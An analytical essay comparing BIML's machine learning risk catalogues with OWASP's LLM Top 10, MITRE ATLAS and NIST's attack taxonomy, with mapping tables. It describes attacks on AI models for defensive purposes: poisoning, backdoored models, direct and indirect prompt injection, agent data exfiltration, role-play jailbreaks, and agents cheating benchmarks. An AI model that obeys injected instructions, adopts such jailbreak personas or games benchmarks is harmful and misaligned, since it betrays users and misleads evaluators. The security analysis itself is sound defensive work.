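# BIML's machine learning risk analyses compared with OWASP, MITRE ATLAS and the NIST attack taxonomy

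## What BIML's two catalogues contain and how to read them

The Berryville Institute of Machine Learning (BIML) is a think tank in Berryville, Virginia, that studies the security of machine learning, meaning software that learns its behaviour from data instead of following rules a programmer wrote. It published catalogues of security risks in January 2020 and January 2024. Three larger bodies publish works that security teams use for similar purposes. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP) runs a list of the ten most critical risks in applications built on large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots. Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10* describes the list as community-maintained. MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, maintains ATLAS, which CoSAI's *Frameworks* describes as a knowledge base of attackers' tactics and techniques, based on observed attacks.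 The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a taxonomy of attacks and defences. Dark Reading's *Researchers Map AI Threat Landscape, Risks* (2024) reported that the taxonomy aims to give the field a common language. Some of these works list risks, while others list attacks or techniques. A risk, in BIML's sense, is a way a design can fail, whether or not anyone is trying to make it fail. An attack is a deliberate act against a system. In MITRE's terms, a technique is the method an attacker uses at one stage, and a tactic is the aim at that stage. Suppose a company trains its spam filter on messages that strangers can submit. The open submission channel is a risk, a spammer who floods it with mislabelled messages is mounting an attack, and the spammer's technique is data poisoning.

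### Who wrote them

Gary McGraw, Harold Figueroa, Victor Shepardson and Richie Bonett wrote the 2020 report. In an interview with Rik Farrow for USENIX, an association of computer systems researchers, McGraw named Figueroa, Bonett and Katie McMahon, a former vice-president of the music-recognition company Shazam, as his co-authors on the 2024 report. McGraw studied AI under Douglas Hofstadter in the 1980s, and the method owes a good deal to his later career in software security at the firm Cigital.

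According to BIML's press release for the second report, *Machine Learning Think Tank Warns of Serious Risks With Large Language Models* (2024), Figueroa co-founded BIML and had earlier directed a machine intelligence laboratory at an intelligence contractor. McGraw told Farrow that Figueroa was working for BIML full time by 2024. The 2020 title page lists him second, with no breakdown of who did what, so credit for any particular risk belongs to the group.

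### The 2020 method

In *An Architectural Risk Analysis of Machine Learning Systems*, McGraw, Figueroa and colleagues (2020) criticize "penetrate and patch", the approach of early software security in which hackers found bugs, vendors fixed them one at a time, and hardly anyone worked on the engineering that kept producing them. They saw machine learning going the same way, with each spectacular new attack getting press coverage. An architectural risk analysis instead starts with a system's design. Analysts go through it component by component and ask what could go wrong with each, before or while engineers build the system.

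Every machine learning system has its own design, so BIML analysed a generic one with nine components. Four are processes (dataset assembly, the learning algorithm, evaluation and the inference algorithm, which runs the finished model). The other five are inputs or outputs of those processes. BIML reasoned that a risk in the generic system will almost certainly apply to any specific one. An engineer therefore maps a real system onto the nine components and then works through the risks under each. McGraw and colleagues demonstrated this on Google's neural translation system, and the table below gives their mapping, with a count of the labelled risks in version 1.0.

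| Component | In Google's translation system | Labelled risks |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Raw data in the world | Wikipedia articles, news sites, internal Google data | 13 |
| 2. Dataset assembly | Cutting text into word pieces and pairing sentences across two languages | 8 |
| 3. Datasets | A training set and a test set | 7 |
| 4. Learning algorithm | An encoder network and a decoder network, joined by an attention module | 11 |
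| 5. Evaluation | Scoring translations of the test set with BLEU, a standard quality measure | 7 |
| 6. Inputs | Sentences in the source language | 5 |
| 7. Model | Millions of learned parameters, plus configured settings | 5 |
| 8. Inference algorithm | The Google Translate interface | 6 |
| 9. Outputs | Sentences in the target language | 7 |
| System-wide | (the system as a whole) | 10 |
| Total | | 79 |

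The ten system-wide risks arise between components or only when the whole system is running. In [system:6:cry wolf], for example, users learn to ignore a component that raises too many false alarms. Others cover discrimination, malicious insiders, denial of service, and errors that spread when a larger decision process treats the model's output as fact.

BIML labels each risk in the form [component:number:name] and also uses these labels for cross-references. It says it ranks the risks within each component, so a lower number should mean a more serious risk, but only roughly, because BIML's own top ten draws on [raw:10:metadata] and [data:7:online].

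The report's introduction gives the total as 78 risks, but the report labels 79. Two of the six entries under the inference algorithm, one on hyperparameters (settings that training does not change) and one on confidence scores, are both numbered 3, so the numbering there stops at 5. Adding up the highest number in each group gives 78, which is probably where the figure came from. The total reaches 78 only if the ten system-wide risks are included, although Adam Shostack, a specialist in threat modelling, listed them separately from the 78 when he coined the name "BIML-78" on the Shostack + Friends Blog.

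Some cross-references are also off by one. For instance, the overfitting entry points to [data:6:online], but the online entry is number 7. Anyone citing a BIML risk should give both its name and its number.

### Two entries read closely

In the short entry [data:1:poisoning], BIML states that an attacker can tamper with any of the first three components, or with all of them in a coordinated way, so that training goes wrong. BIML connects the danger to how much a machine learning system depends on its data, and asks the engineer to consider what fraction of the training data an attacker could control, and to what extent. The entry offers no test for detecting poisoned data and no threshold for an acceptable fraction.

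BIML lists controls after the risks for most components, some tied to a particular label and some generic. Neither of the two controls under datasets deals with poisoning. The controls that help against it are under raw data and dataset assembly: protecting the sources, screening for outliers before training, and keeping datasets under version control. Version 1.0 has 26 controls for its 79 entries, and none for outputs or system-wide risks, so it is much more useful for identifying risks than for fixing them.

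The risk [alg:2:reproducibility] can arise without an attacker. McGraw and colleagues write that people in the field report machine learning results sloppily and often omit critical details. Repeating a training run on a different graphics processor, even one with identical specifications, can produce dramatically different results. Academic researchers tend to tune their own system until it beats an untuned baseline. An engineer who trusts the published result then has too much confidence in the system.

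Many security catalogues would leave this out as a quality problem, but BIML keeps it on the premise that "no system that is unreliable and fragile can be secure." The whole catalogue relies on that premise. A reader who rejects it will find a fair number of the entries off topic, such as [alg:8:oscillation], on training that never settles, and [eval:5:catastrophic forgetting], on a network so full of overlapping information that it loses what it had learned.

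### The 2020 top ten

From the long list the authors picked what they considered the ten most important risks:

1. Adversarial examples: inputs altered, often very slightly, to make a model misclassify them
2. Data poisoning
3. Online system manipulation: nudging a system that keeps learning while in use
4. Transfer learning attack: compromising a base model that others then fine-tune
5. Data confidentiality: sensitive training data that an attacker can extract from the model
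6. Data trustworthiness
7. Reproducibility
8. Overfitting: memorising the training data instead of learning from it
9. Encoding integrity: bias or error that enters when engineers convert data into a form the model can use
10. Output integrity: tampering with results between the model and whoever relies on them

An item here can combine several entries. Online system manipulation, for example, combines a risk in the learning algorithm, one in the inference algorithm and one in the datasets. BIML selected the items by judgment, without a scoring formula or incident counts. It put adversarial examples first, while also complaining that the topic gets so much attention that it overshadows the others.

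BIML calls data the most important aspect of a system to secure, and the first three components, which cover data, account for 28 of the 69 component risks. But the number of entries for a component is a poor guide to its importance. The learning algorithm has the second-longest list, yet BIML writes that it presents far less of a risk than the data.

### Six categories of attack

McGraw and colleagues distinguish attacks from risks, treating an attack as a coordinated exploit of a set of risks. Someone poisoning a dataset might rely on loose access controls ([raw:3:storage]), a predictable random-number source used to split the data ([assembly:8:random]) and a colleague inside the company ([system:8:insider]). BIML's attack taxonomy, published in May 2019 before the risk list, sorts attacks into six categories by how and where the attacker compromises the system.

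| Where | Manipulating behaviour | Extracting information |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Publishing bogus data to skew a financial forecasting model | Querying or inspecting a model to learn details of its training data |
| Input | Altering a stop sign so that a classifier takes it for a speed limit sign | Working back from a recommended drug dose to features of a patient's medical record |
| Model | Publishing a model with hidden behaviour, for others to adopt and the attacker to exploit later | Copying a model's behaviour or parameters |

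Data and input are hard to separate in a system that keeps learning, because its inputs later become training data. The taxonomy distinguishes manipulation of the two by effect. Input manipulation changes the response to the malicious input itself, while data manipulation changes responses to later inputs. Researchers use "model inversion" both for extracting training data and for recovering a secret input, so two catalogues that use the phrase may not mean the same attack. The taxonomy covers attacks on the learning system itself and mostly leaves out attacks on the surrounding infrastructure.

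### The 2024 analysis of large language models

BIML's second catalogue, BIML-LLM24, applies the same procedure to large language models (LLMs). *BIML Results*, the Berryville Institute of Machine Learning's results page, says the catalogue is meant to show how the BIML-78 can be adapted to a particular use and to account for LLM risks in detail. Both reports carry a Creative Commons share-alike licence, according to Sørensen and Bremseth's *Elevation of MLsec*, a card game based on them. Teams may therefore copy and rework the entries if they publish the result on similar terms.

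When BIML redrew its generic model for LLMs, four of the nine components ended up inside a black box, McGraw said in Decipher's *Q&A*. A company that trains its own spam filter chooses the training data, decides how to divide it and judges when the model is good enough. If it uses a vendor's LLM instead, the vendor has already made all of those choices for the foundation model, a large general-purpose model on which others build.

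McGraw described three stages of learning to Farrow. First, the network learns to predict the next piece of text by training on an enormous scrape of the internet. Second, people fine-tune it by showing it what a good answer looks like. The vendor carries out these two stages where users can't see them. Third, prompt engineering steers the model through the text it is given, without deeply changing the network.

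BIML's LLM report sorts 81 risks by component and adds groups for the black box and for the system as a whole, according to the report's summary, reprinted in jmason.ie's blog post *An Architectural Risk Analysis of Large Language Models* (2024). The black-box group has 23 risks, or 28% of the total, and the summary calls understanding and managing them the biggest challenge in using LLMs securely.

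McGraw and Farrow discussed seven of the new top ten risks. The first on the list is recursive pollution, in which models produce confident errors, people post the output online, and the next round of scraping feeds it back into training. McGraw explained the effect to Decipher using a bell curve whose tails are cut off and whose middle swells with each round of learning, so rare and subtle material disappears while common errors grow. The 2020 catalogue included an early version of this risk in [raw:8:looping], with a rumour that Google Translate had once trained on its own translations, but BIML left it out of that year's top ten. McGraw cited a paper by Shumailov as evidence, but gave no figure for how much model-written text any real training set contained.

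The next risk is data debt. Training sets are too big to check, so whatever is wrong in them stays in the model. Improper use means using a text predictor for tasks other than predicting text, and the interview gives medicine as an example. As an example of prompt manipulation, McGraw described a chatbot that refused a request, then complied after he asked it to pretend to be Bard, Google's chatbot. Poison in the data continues the second item on the 2020 list. Data ownership covers copyright claims and the recovery of protected works from a model.

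Encoding integrity has kept its name from 2020, but the problem has changed. Engineers used to choose how to represent the data, whereas an LLM builds most of its own representation during training. McGraw expects that representation to be "nonhuman in very interesting ways".

### The case for regulating foundation models first

BIML wants governments to regulate the makers of foundation models before they regulate anyone downstream. It argues that buyers have no useful metrics for comparing models and can't see the decisions the vendor made. Most firms can't build a model from scratch either. McGraw put the cost in 2024 at over $100 million, and the companies with the largest collections of data had stopped sharing them, a situation he calls data feudalism. Training a vendor's model further on in-house data doesn't help, McGraw told TechTarget, because it only hides the black-box risks more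 deeply.

He does not think testing from outside is a substitute either. He compared red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to see what breaks, to penetration testing of ordinary software, because it can find faults but cannot show that a system is secure. He accused NIST of believing that a system which withstands the known attacks is safe. That seems unfair to at least Apostol Vassilev, a co-author of the NIST taxonomy, who told Dark Reading in the month the BIML report came out that practically all existing mitigations were "limited and incomplete".

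BIML mostly asks for disclosure. The report makes a suggestion to regulators for each of the 23 black-box risks. McGraw wants something like the ingredients label on a can of food, which would show what sources went into a model and how its maker fine-tuned it. In Decipher's *For AI Risk, ‘The Real Answer Has to be Regulation’*, he asked for a list of exactly what each vendor had scraped.

A label of that kind would do less than the rhetoric around it suggests. When Farrow asked whether labelling the data would help, McGraw answered that it would give some idea of what the model had become but would not explain how it works. Data debt is another problem. If nobody can check a training set of that size, a vendor can truthfully list a web forum as a source without knowing what the model took from it. McGraw also told TechTarget that open-source models carry the same risks as closed ones, so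 publishing a model's parameters would not be enough. Disclosure would help buyers choose between vendors and give regulators somewhere to start, but the maker would still have to reduce the risks, which is presumably why BIML also wants rules on how companies build the models.

### BIML's work since 2024

In May 2026, the Berryville Institute of Machine Learning (BIML) released a paper on measurement, *No Security Meter for AI*, and announced it in a newsletter. In the announcement, BIML calls it "our paper" and names no individual authors. McGraw has presented the same argument in a seminar at Purdue University.

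BIML argues that buyers can't determine from a benchmark score whether an AI system is secure. Publishing a benchmark contaminates it because later models may train on the answers, and most benchmarks measure something narrow. BIML cites UC Berkeley research which found that eight prominent benchmarks for AI agents could be cheated to get near-perfect scores without completing any tasks. Security is even harder to score because it is a property of the whole system, and a model that does well on security tasks may itself be insecure.

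BIML's alternative comes from software security, which over about 30 years moved from outside testing to code analysis and architectural risk analysis, and then to measuring what companies actually do. The standard BIML has in mind is the Building Security In Maturity Model. For now, BIML recommends cleaning up training data and applying good assurance processes. McGraw has also turned his podcast from software security to machine learning security, as he announced in *Silver Bullet Security Podcast 154* (2026).

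## How OWASP, MITRE ATLAS and NIST decide what to list

BIML's analysts list a risk when they can work out from the design of a generic system how it could fail, even if nobody has seen it happen. Entries in the other three catalogues need some support from outside the analysis, and the kind of support differs by catalogue.

| | OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications | MITRE ATLAS | NIST AI 100-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
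| One entry | A category of risk in an application | A technique | A class of attack, with a definition |
| What admits it | A vote among practitioners, adjusted by incident records | At minimum, a demonstration in research | A place in the research literature |
| Main readers | Developers, architects, security teams | Defenders and red teams | Writers of standards and practice guides |
| New versions | About once a year | Monthly | Every year or two |

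### OWASP: a vote checked against incidents

OWASP (2026) published the current edition of its list on 3 August 2026. Each entry explains a risk, gives attack scenarios and suggests mitigations. The table shows the ten risks in order, with their 2025 rankings from *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), an account of the new edition by the security vendor Invicti.

| 2026 | Entry | 2025 | What it covers |
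|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prompt injection | 1 | Input that makes the model follow an attacker's instructions, now including instructions hidden in images, audio or video |
| 2 | Sensitive information disclosure | 2 | Confidential data that reaches people through an unauthorised channel |
| 3 | Excessive agency | 6 | More functions, permissions or autonomy than the task needs |
| 4 | Supply chain | 3 | Compromised third-party models, training data and model files |
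| 5 | Data and model poisoning | 4 | Tampering with training data or with fine-tuning |
| 6 | Unbounded consumption | 10 | Requests that run up huge costs or exhaust the service |
| 7 | Misinformation | 9 | Wrong output that is credible enough to influence a person or another program |
| 8 | Hidden context exposure | 7 | Leaks of system prompts, tool descriptions and other material not meant for users |
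| 9 | Vector and embedding weaknesses | 8 | Flaws in the search layer that supplies a model with documents or memories |
| 10 | Improper output handling | 5 | Other software acting on the model's output without checking it |

The numbers belong to an edition. LLM07 meant system prompt leakage in 2025 and means misinformation now, so a citation needs the year.

The entries also differ in kind. Prompt injection is an attack. Excessive agency is a flaw in the application's setup, and it can do damage even when the model just misreads an ambiguous request. Misinformation is a bad result that needs no attacker. The OWASP list is therefore closer to BIML's idea of a risk than its reputation as a list of attacks suggests, but it covers only applications built on language models and treats the model as a component of the application. A separate OWASP list, first published in December 2025, covers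 agents, which are models that call tools, keep memories between sessions and act on their own. Invicti advises teams that deploy anything close to an agent to use both lists.

Earlier editions relied on practitioners' judgment alone. For 2026 the project also collected records of 7,714 incidents. According to ReversingLabs, another vendor, they came from public vulnerability databases and a database of harms caused by AI. Steve Wilson, the project's founder and co-chair, told ReversingLabs that classifiers then picked out the 6,639 records (86%) with enough detail to sort. In its announcement of the edition, OWASP (2026) refers more loosely to "thousands of real-world AI security incidents".

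The vote carries three-quarters of the weight and the incident data one-quarter. ReversingLabs reports that the project leaders chose this split because one noisy year of data could otherwise override the practitioners' collective judgment. They consider a quarter enough to move an entry by a tier when the vote and the data are far apart.

The practitioner vote and the incident record differ most on prompt injection and misinformation. Practitioners voted prompt injection first, but it would have missed the top ten on incidents alone. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* quotes OWASP's explanation that "teams fight injection hard, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database". OWASP calls this a defense effect. Misinformation ranked near the bottom of the vote but near the top of the incident record, and it rose only two places.

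Neither Invicti nor ReversingLabs gives the formula that combines the two sources, so a reader can't rebuild the order from the published weights. A simple weighted average of ranks would not produce this list. Prompt injection came first in the vote and eleventh at best on incidents, so its average would be at best 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 11 = 3.5. Invicti reports that the vote and the data fully agree on sensitive information disclosure. If it came second on both, its average would be 2, and it should have taken first place. Perhaps the project combined scores instead of ranks, which could let a lopsided vote outweigh a low incident ranking, or adjusted for the defense effect.

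The defense effect is plausible, but the count would also be low if attackers seldom tried prompt injection or if vulnerability databases recorded it poorly. Those databases mostly hold flaws in particular products that a vendor can fix, and prompt injection often isn't one. The choice of sources may also raise the count for misinformation, since a database of AI harms is likely to include cases of confident error. One gap between vote and data is interpreted as a sign of good defenses and the other as a blind spot among practitioners. Both interpretations could be right, but the counts can't establish either.

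A better argument for ranking prompt injection first, and one that doesn't depend on counting, is that each mitigation lowers the odds of an attack without eliminating it. Jason Soroko of the security company Sectigo told ReversingLabs that instructions and data reach a language model through the same channel, the text it reads. Database programmers solved a similar problem, SQL injection, with queries that keep commands and data apart, but language models have no equivalent. Wilson said the community had thought three years earlier that enough care could largely prevent prompt injection, and that this had proved false. OWASP's main advice now is to assume that someone will fool the model and to design the surrounding system so that nothing important breaks.

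An appendix to the 2026 edition maps the ten entries to nine outside frameworks. According to Invicti's list, these include ATLAS and two NIST documents, but not NIST's attack taxonomy.

### ATLAS: techniques with a grade of evidence

MITRE arranges ATLAS as a matrix, with tactics as the columns and techniques beneath them, some divided into sub-techniques. The layout comes from ATT&CK, MITRE's older knowledge base of attacks on ordinary computer networks. The July 2026 release of MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026) has 16 tactics, and 14 of them have a cross-reference to the matching ATT&CK tactic. The other two are specific to AI. AI Model Access covers the ways an attacker can reach a model, from using a product that contains it to knowing its internals. AI Attack Staging covers preparation, such as training a stand-in model to rehearse the attack on.

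An ATLAS technique is a small piece of an attack. In AML.T0002, Acquire Public AI Artifacts, an attacker searches public repositories for models, datasets or configuration files that the victim may be using. The entry links to possible next steps, such as building a proxy of the victim's model or using pieces of the real model to craft inputs that deceive it. Labels show whether a technique applies to predictive, generative or agentic AI.

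Mitigations are countermeasures, and case studies describe whole attacks as combinations of techniques. CyberDefenders' *What Is MITRE ATLAS?* recounts one from 2020, in which Microsoft's red team attacked an internal model that approved requests for cloud resources. The team queried the model until it could build a working copy, looked for inputs that the copy got wrong, and used them to make the real model approve requests it should have refused. CyberDefenders describes ATLAS's case studies as real attacks on real systems, though the attackers in this one worked for the system's owner.

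The maturity field deals with that difference. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) introduced it in data version 5.0.0, with three levels:

- Feasible: the technique has worked in a research or academic setting.
- Demonstrated: it has worked in a red-team exercise or a demonstration on a realistic system.
- Realized: a real attacker has used it in an incident.

A technique needs only the lowest maturity level to enter ATLAS, so it can be listed before any criminal has tried it. CoSAI's description of ATLAS as based on observed attacks fits the Realized entries much better than the Feasible ones. A sub-technique can have a different level from its parent. For example, Acquire Public AI Artifacts is Realized, but its sub-technique for datasets is only Demonstrated. A team that uses the website's maturity filter to set priorities should check the level of each specific entry, not just its parent technique.

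ATLAS has grown quickly. Version 5.0.0, from September 2025, had 15 tactics, 66 techniques, 46 sub-techniques, 26 mitigations and 33 case studies. By CyberDefenders' count, the May 2026 release had 16 tactics, about 101 techniques and 57 case studies. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) credits much of the new material to a project with 16 companies, among them Microsoft, CrowdStrike and several banks. MITRE also made it easier for outsiders to submit techniques and switched to monthly releases. Because more people were looking for attacks and reporting them, the growth is only weak evidence that attacks became more common. Any count needs a release number, since the totals change so quickly.

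Many of the additions concern agents. The first 14 agent techniques and sub-techniques came from a collaboration with Zenity, a company that sells security for AI agents. An attacker can use them to study an agent's configuration to learn which tools it has and what triggers it, steal the credentials stored there, or plant text in the agent's memory. The attacker can then get data out through the agent's own tools, without having to run malicious software on anyone's computer. For example, if an assistant can read incoming email and send email, an attacker could email it instructions to forward the contents of a mailbox.

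MITRE began adding mitigations for agents in October 2025. One limits an agent's permissions to what its task requires. Another restricts tool use once untrusted data has entered the model's context, either by blocking automatic calls or by asking the user to confirm them. A third requires a person to approve actions. MITRE acknowledges that approvals slow work down, so the amount of oversight should depend on the consequences of the action. For memory, MITRE recommends recording where each stored item came from and keeping a way to return to a known good version. An architectural review would recommend similar design measures, but MITRE arrived at them by starting from attacks.

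### NIST: definitions for other people's standards

NIST published the current final edition of AI 100-2 in March 2025. AI 100-2 first divides AI into predictive and generative AI. Predictive AI classifies or forecasts, as a spam filter does, and the main attacks on it are evasion (inputs that cause a wrong answer), poisoning and attacks on privacy. Generative AI produces text, images or other content. The main categories of attack on it are supply-chain attacks, direct prompting attacks by the user, and indirect prompt injection, in which the attacker places instructions in a web page or document that the model reads.

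NIST then sorts attacks by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. The goals are to make a system unavailable, corrupt its results or extract private information. For generative AI, NIST adds misuse, which means getting a model to produce what its maker tried to prevent. Capabilities include controlling the training data, controlling the model itself and sending it queries. Knowledge ranges from white-box, where the attacker knows everything about the model, to black-box, where the attacker sees only its outputs.

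A spammer who wants to get one advertisement past a filter has the goal of corrupting the filter's result. If the spammer can only send messages and see which ones arrive, the capability is query access and the knowledge is black-box. A former employee with a copy of the filter could have the same goal with white-box knowledge, and can work out a successful message without sending any. Limiting the number of test messages would therefore slow the spammer but not the former employee.

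NIST gives each class of attack an identifier, such as NISTAML.018 for direct prompt injection and NISTAML.015 for indirect prompt injection. Teams that use different words for an attack can use its identifier to confirm they mean the same one. The identifiers don't rank attacks and, unlike ATLAS's maturity field, don't indicate whether anyone has used an attack outside a laboratory.

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin, 2026), a NIST draft dated 9 November 2026, is presumably the successor to AI 100-2. It has the same full title and the same sorting by goal, capability and knowledge, but a new series number, SP 2400-102. Until NIST finishes the draft, the 2025 edition of AI 100-2 is safer to cite.

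### The quarrel over method

BIML has criticized NIST's approach twice. In 2020 it called its own taxonomy of attacks simpler and more practical than the draft NIST had published in 2019. The claim that it is simpler is hard to dispute, since BIML has six categories in a grid, while NIST's draft was a hierarchy of attacks, defences and consequences. Whether the grid is more practical depends on the job. A reviewer with a system diagram can go through six categories in one meeting. But BIML puts copying a model through its public interface in the same category as copying its parameters directly, although the defences against them have little in common. A tester planning an exercise has to decide what the simulated attacker knows and can access, and NIST's scheme includes those distinctions. NIST has also replaced its 2019 draft more than once since BIML made the comparison.

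McGraw later made a more serious charge, that NIST considers a system safe once it withstands the known attacks. He is right that NIST works from known attacks, since AI 100-2 organizes attacks that researchers have already published. It leaves out failures that no one has thought to exploit.

NIST's text doesn't support the rest of the charge. Its stated purpose is to provide a common language that standards and practice guides can draw on, and it contains no test for a system to pass. Its assessment of defences is also pessimistic, consistent with Vassilev's low opinion of existing mitigations, quoted in Dark Reading. The 2025 edition singles out three of the many proposed defences against evasion as having held up: training on adversarial examples, randomized smoothing (averaging the model's answers over noisy copies of an input) and formal verification. It also describes their drawbacks.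 The first two reduce accuracy, and the third takes so much computation that it is hard to use on large models. The document also discusses theoretical limits on how robust a model can be. Hamin promises methods for "mitigating and managing the consequences" of attacks, which suggests that NIST doesn't expect to stop them all.

A narrower version of McGraw's complaint holds up, because people can easily treat a catalogue of attacks as a checklist. A team that has tried every listed attack without success will be tempted to report that the system is secure, although it has learned nothing about unlisted attacks and little about cleverer versions of the listed ones. This applies to ATLAS at least as much as to NIST, because ATLAS comes with playbooks for running its techniques. A warning in the text won't prevent the mistake if the customer has asked for a pass-or-fail result.

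Still, attack lists that rest on evidence have advantages over BIML's. Evidence can contradict the experts. Hundreds of practitioners put misinformation near the bottom of OWASP's vote, and only the incident record suggested that they were wrong. BIML chose its 2020 top ten by judgment alone, so nothing in its method could have exposed a similar error. Evidence also helps a small team, which can't deal with 78 risks at once, justify starting with techniques that real attackers have used. Managers also tend to find a working exploit more convincing than an argument about design.

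Evidence arrives late, though, and only where someone can see the failure. ReversingLabs quotes Wilson as saying that 2026 was the first year with enough data to factor into OWASP's decision, and that the risks were purely theoretical when the list began. A firm that waited for incidents would have built its applications before that data existed. The wait could be much longer for faults inside a foundation model. If a vendor trained its model on bad data, customers may see scattered wrong answers for years without anyone connecting them or filing a report. BIML's method can list that risk as soon as someone draws the diagram.

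## Which entries match and which have no counterpart

Nobody seems to have published a mapping between BIML's catalogues and the other three. Such a mapping would show a team that has reviewed a system against one catalogue how much of another it has already covered. The frameworks that Cyber Security News lists from the mapping appendix in OWASP's 2026 edition don't include BIML's catalogues. OWASP added a separate crosswalk to industry frameworks on 1 September 2026. A software package described in pkgstats' *GenAI Security Crosswalk* connects OWASP's lists to 20 frameworks, including the payment-card security standard and the EU's rules for financial firms, but not BIML or AI 100-2.

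The verdicts in the tables below are therefore original judgments based on the wording of the entries, and no catalogue's publisher has endorsed them. They follow this rule:

- Full match: every case that belongs under one entry also belongs under the other.
- Partial match: some cases belong under both entries and some under only one.
- No match: the closest entry describes a different failure, even if both failures could occur in one incident.

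The comparison covers only systems that both catalogues address, so OWASP's omission of image classifiers doesn't count as a missing match. Several entries can count together as one counterpart. An ATLAS technique includes its sub-techniques.

### BIML's attack categories

The NIST identifiers in the table below come from the index of AI 100-2. Readers can check the ATLAS identifiers against a particular release using the single data file described in MITRE's *ATLAS Data*.

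| BIML category | NIST AI 100-2 | MITRE ATLAS | OWASP 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data manipulation | Full: data poisoning (NISTAML.013) and its targeted and backdoor forms (.024, .023) | Full: Poison Training Data (AML.T0020) | Partial: LLM05 Data and model poisoning |
| Input manipulation | Full: evasion (.022), direct and indirect prompt injection (.018, .015) | Full: Evade AI Model (AML.T0015), LLM Prompt Injection (AML.T0051) | Partial: LLM01 Prompt injection |
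| Model manipulation | Full: supply-chain model poisoning (.051) | Full: Publish Poisoned Models (AML.T0058) | Partial: LLM04 Supply chain |
| Data extraction | Full: reconstruction, membership inference, property inference, training data attacks (.032, .033, .034, .037) | Partial: Exfiltration via AI Inference API (AML.T0024) | Partial: LLM02 Sensitive information disclosure |
| Input extraction | Partial: prompt extraction (.035), leaks from user interactions (.036) | Partial: AML.T0024 | Partial: LLM08 Hidden context exposure |
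| Model extraction | Full: model extraction (.031) | Partial: AML.T0024 | Partial: LLM02 Sensitive information disclosure |

Every category has at least a partial counterpart in each of the other frameworks. This is unsurprising because BIML and NIST both classified attacks that researchers had already published. The partial matches with ATLAS come from one broad technique, AML.T0024, which covers stealing either the training data or the model itself through the model's query interface. BIML separates those two aims and also includes attackers who inspect a model file directly.

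OWASP has no full match because its entries are organized by what goes wrong in an application. A leak belongs under LLM02 whether the secret came from the training data or from a document the application fetched. *Framework Mapping and Comparison*, an independent mapping of OWASP entries to ATLAS, links LLM02 to AML.T0024 and to AML.T0044, which concerns full access to a model. It links prompt injection to AML.T0051 and to AML.T0043, Craft Adversarial Data. The link to AML.T0043 is looser because that technique covers preparing malicious inputs, including ones that contain no instructions.

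### OWASP's ten entries

The next table starts from OWASP's list. The BIML-LLM24 column covers only the seven top-ten risks that McGraw and Farrow discussed, plus the black-box group. "None" in that column means that none of these matches the OWASP entry, though another of the 81 risks might.

| OWASP 2026 | BIML-78 | BIML-LLM24 |
|---|---|---|
| LLM01 Prompt injection | Partial: [input:2:controlled input stream], [system:9:API encoding] | Partial: prompt manipulation |
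| LLM02 Sensitive information disclosure | Partial: [raw:1:data confidentiality], [model:4:training set reveal] | Partial: data ownership |
| LLM03 Excessive agency | None | None |
| LLM04 Supply chain | Partial: [data:2:transfer], [model:2:Trojan], [alg:11:parameters] | Partial: black-box group |
| LLM05 Data and model poisoning | Full: [data:1:poisoning], [data:6:supervisor], [model:2:Trojan] | Partial: poison in the data |
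| LLM06 Unbounded consumption | Partial: [system:10:denial of service] | None |
| LLM07 Misinformation | Partial: [system:2:overconfidence], [system:5:error propagation] | Partial: recursive pollution, improper use |
| LLM08 Hidden context exposure | None | None |
| LLM09 Vector and embedding weaknesses | Partial: [alg:6:confidentiality], [data:4:storage] | None |
| LLM10 Improper output handling | Partial: [system:5:error propagation] | None |

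The two tables give these counts:

| Comparison | Full | Partial | None |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIML's categories with NIST | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| BIML's categories with ATLAS | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| BIML's categories with OWASP | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| OWASP's entries with the BIML-78 | 1 | 7 | 2 |
| OWASP's entries with BIML-LLM24 | 0 | 5 | 5 |

A looser rule would turn several partial matches into full ones, so the counts are better for comparing columns than for scoring a catalogue. The single full match in the second table is also a little generous. The previous edition of that OWASP entry, *LLM04:2025 Data and Model Poisoning*, includes a scenario in which an attacker biases the output through prompt injection, which needn't alter the training data.

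Hidden context exposure fits under input extraction in BIML's attack taxonomy, but no numbered risk in the BIML-78 describes it. An attacker who reconstructs a chatbot's secret instructions from its answers is recovering a hidden input from visible outputs. A reviewer who reads only the numbered risks would miss this attack.

### Near matches that mislead

McGraw's examples of BIML's "prompt manipulation", which sounds like another name for prompt injection, all involve input typed by the user. In one, a chatbot complied after he had it pretend to be Bard. In another, which he described to Farrow, a user enters the word "poem" a thousand times, and the model drops its safety training and goes back to plain text prediction, even though the input contains no instruction in the ordinary sense.

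OWASP's entry also covers indirect prompt injection, in which the user is the victim because the instructions arrive in an email or web page that the assistant reads. A team could cover BIML's risk by typing hostile prompts into a chat box, without ever testing what the assistant does with incoming email. The 2020 catalogue comes closer to the cause in [system:9:API encoding], which warns against mixing data with commands, although that entry is about software interfaces, not prompts.

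BIML's transfer risk, [data:2:transfer], covers only part of OWASP's supply chain entry. It concerns a team fine-tuning a base model that someone else trained. The 2025 version of OWASP's entry, as summarized in the University of Illinois' *Cybersecurity, Large Language Model (LLM) Code Review Discussion Questions*, also covers outdated software packages, insecure plugins and badly managed dataset licences. BIML has a separate entry for legally encumbered data, [raw:4:legal], but no comparable entry for packages. Like OWASP, MITRE's *SAFEAI Full Report* counts third-party libraries and frameworks as supply-chain risks.

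The transfer risk also includes attacks that a supply-chain check won't catch. Suppose a bank fine-tunes a popular open model that nobody has tampered with. An attacker can download the same model and work out inputs that fool it, and those inputs may also fool the bank's private version.

Two other pairs of entries have similar names but describe different problems. McGraw told Farrow that encoding integrity has to do with embeddings, the numerical form in which a model represents text. OWASP's "vector and embedding weaknesses" is about the search layer that uses embeddings to find documents, so fixing one problem would not fix the other. BIML's [output:1:direct] concerns an attacker who changes a model's output on its way to the receiver, and cryptographic signatures would help with that. They would not help with OWASP's improper output handling, in which the output arrives exactly as the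 model wrote it and the receiving program runs it unchecked.

### What BIML lists and the others mostly leave out

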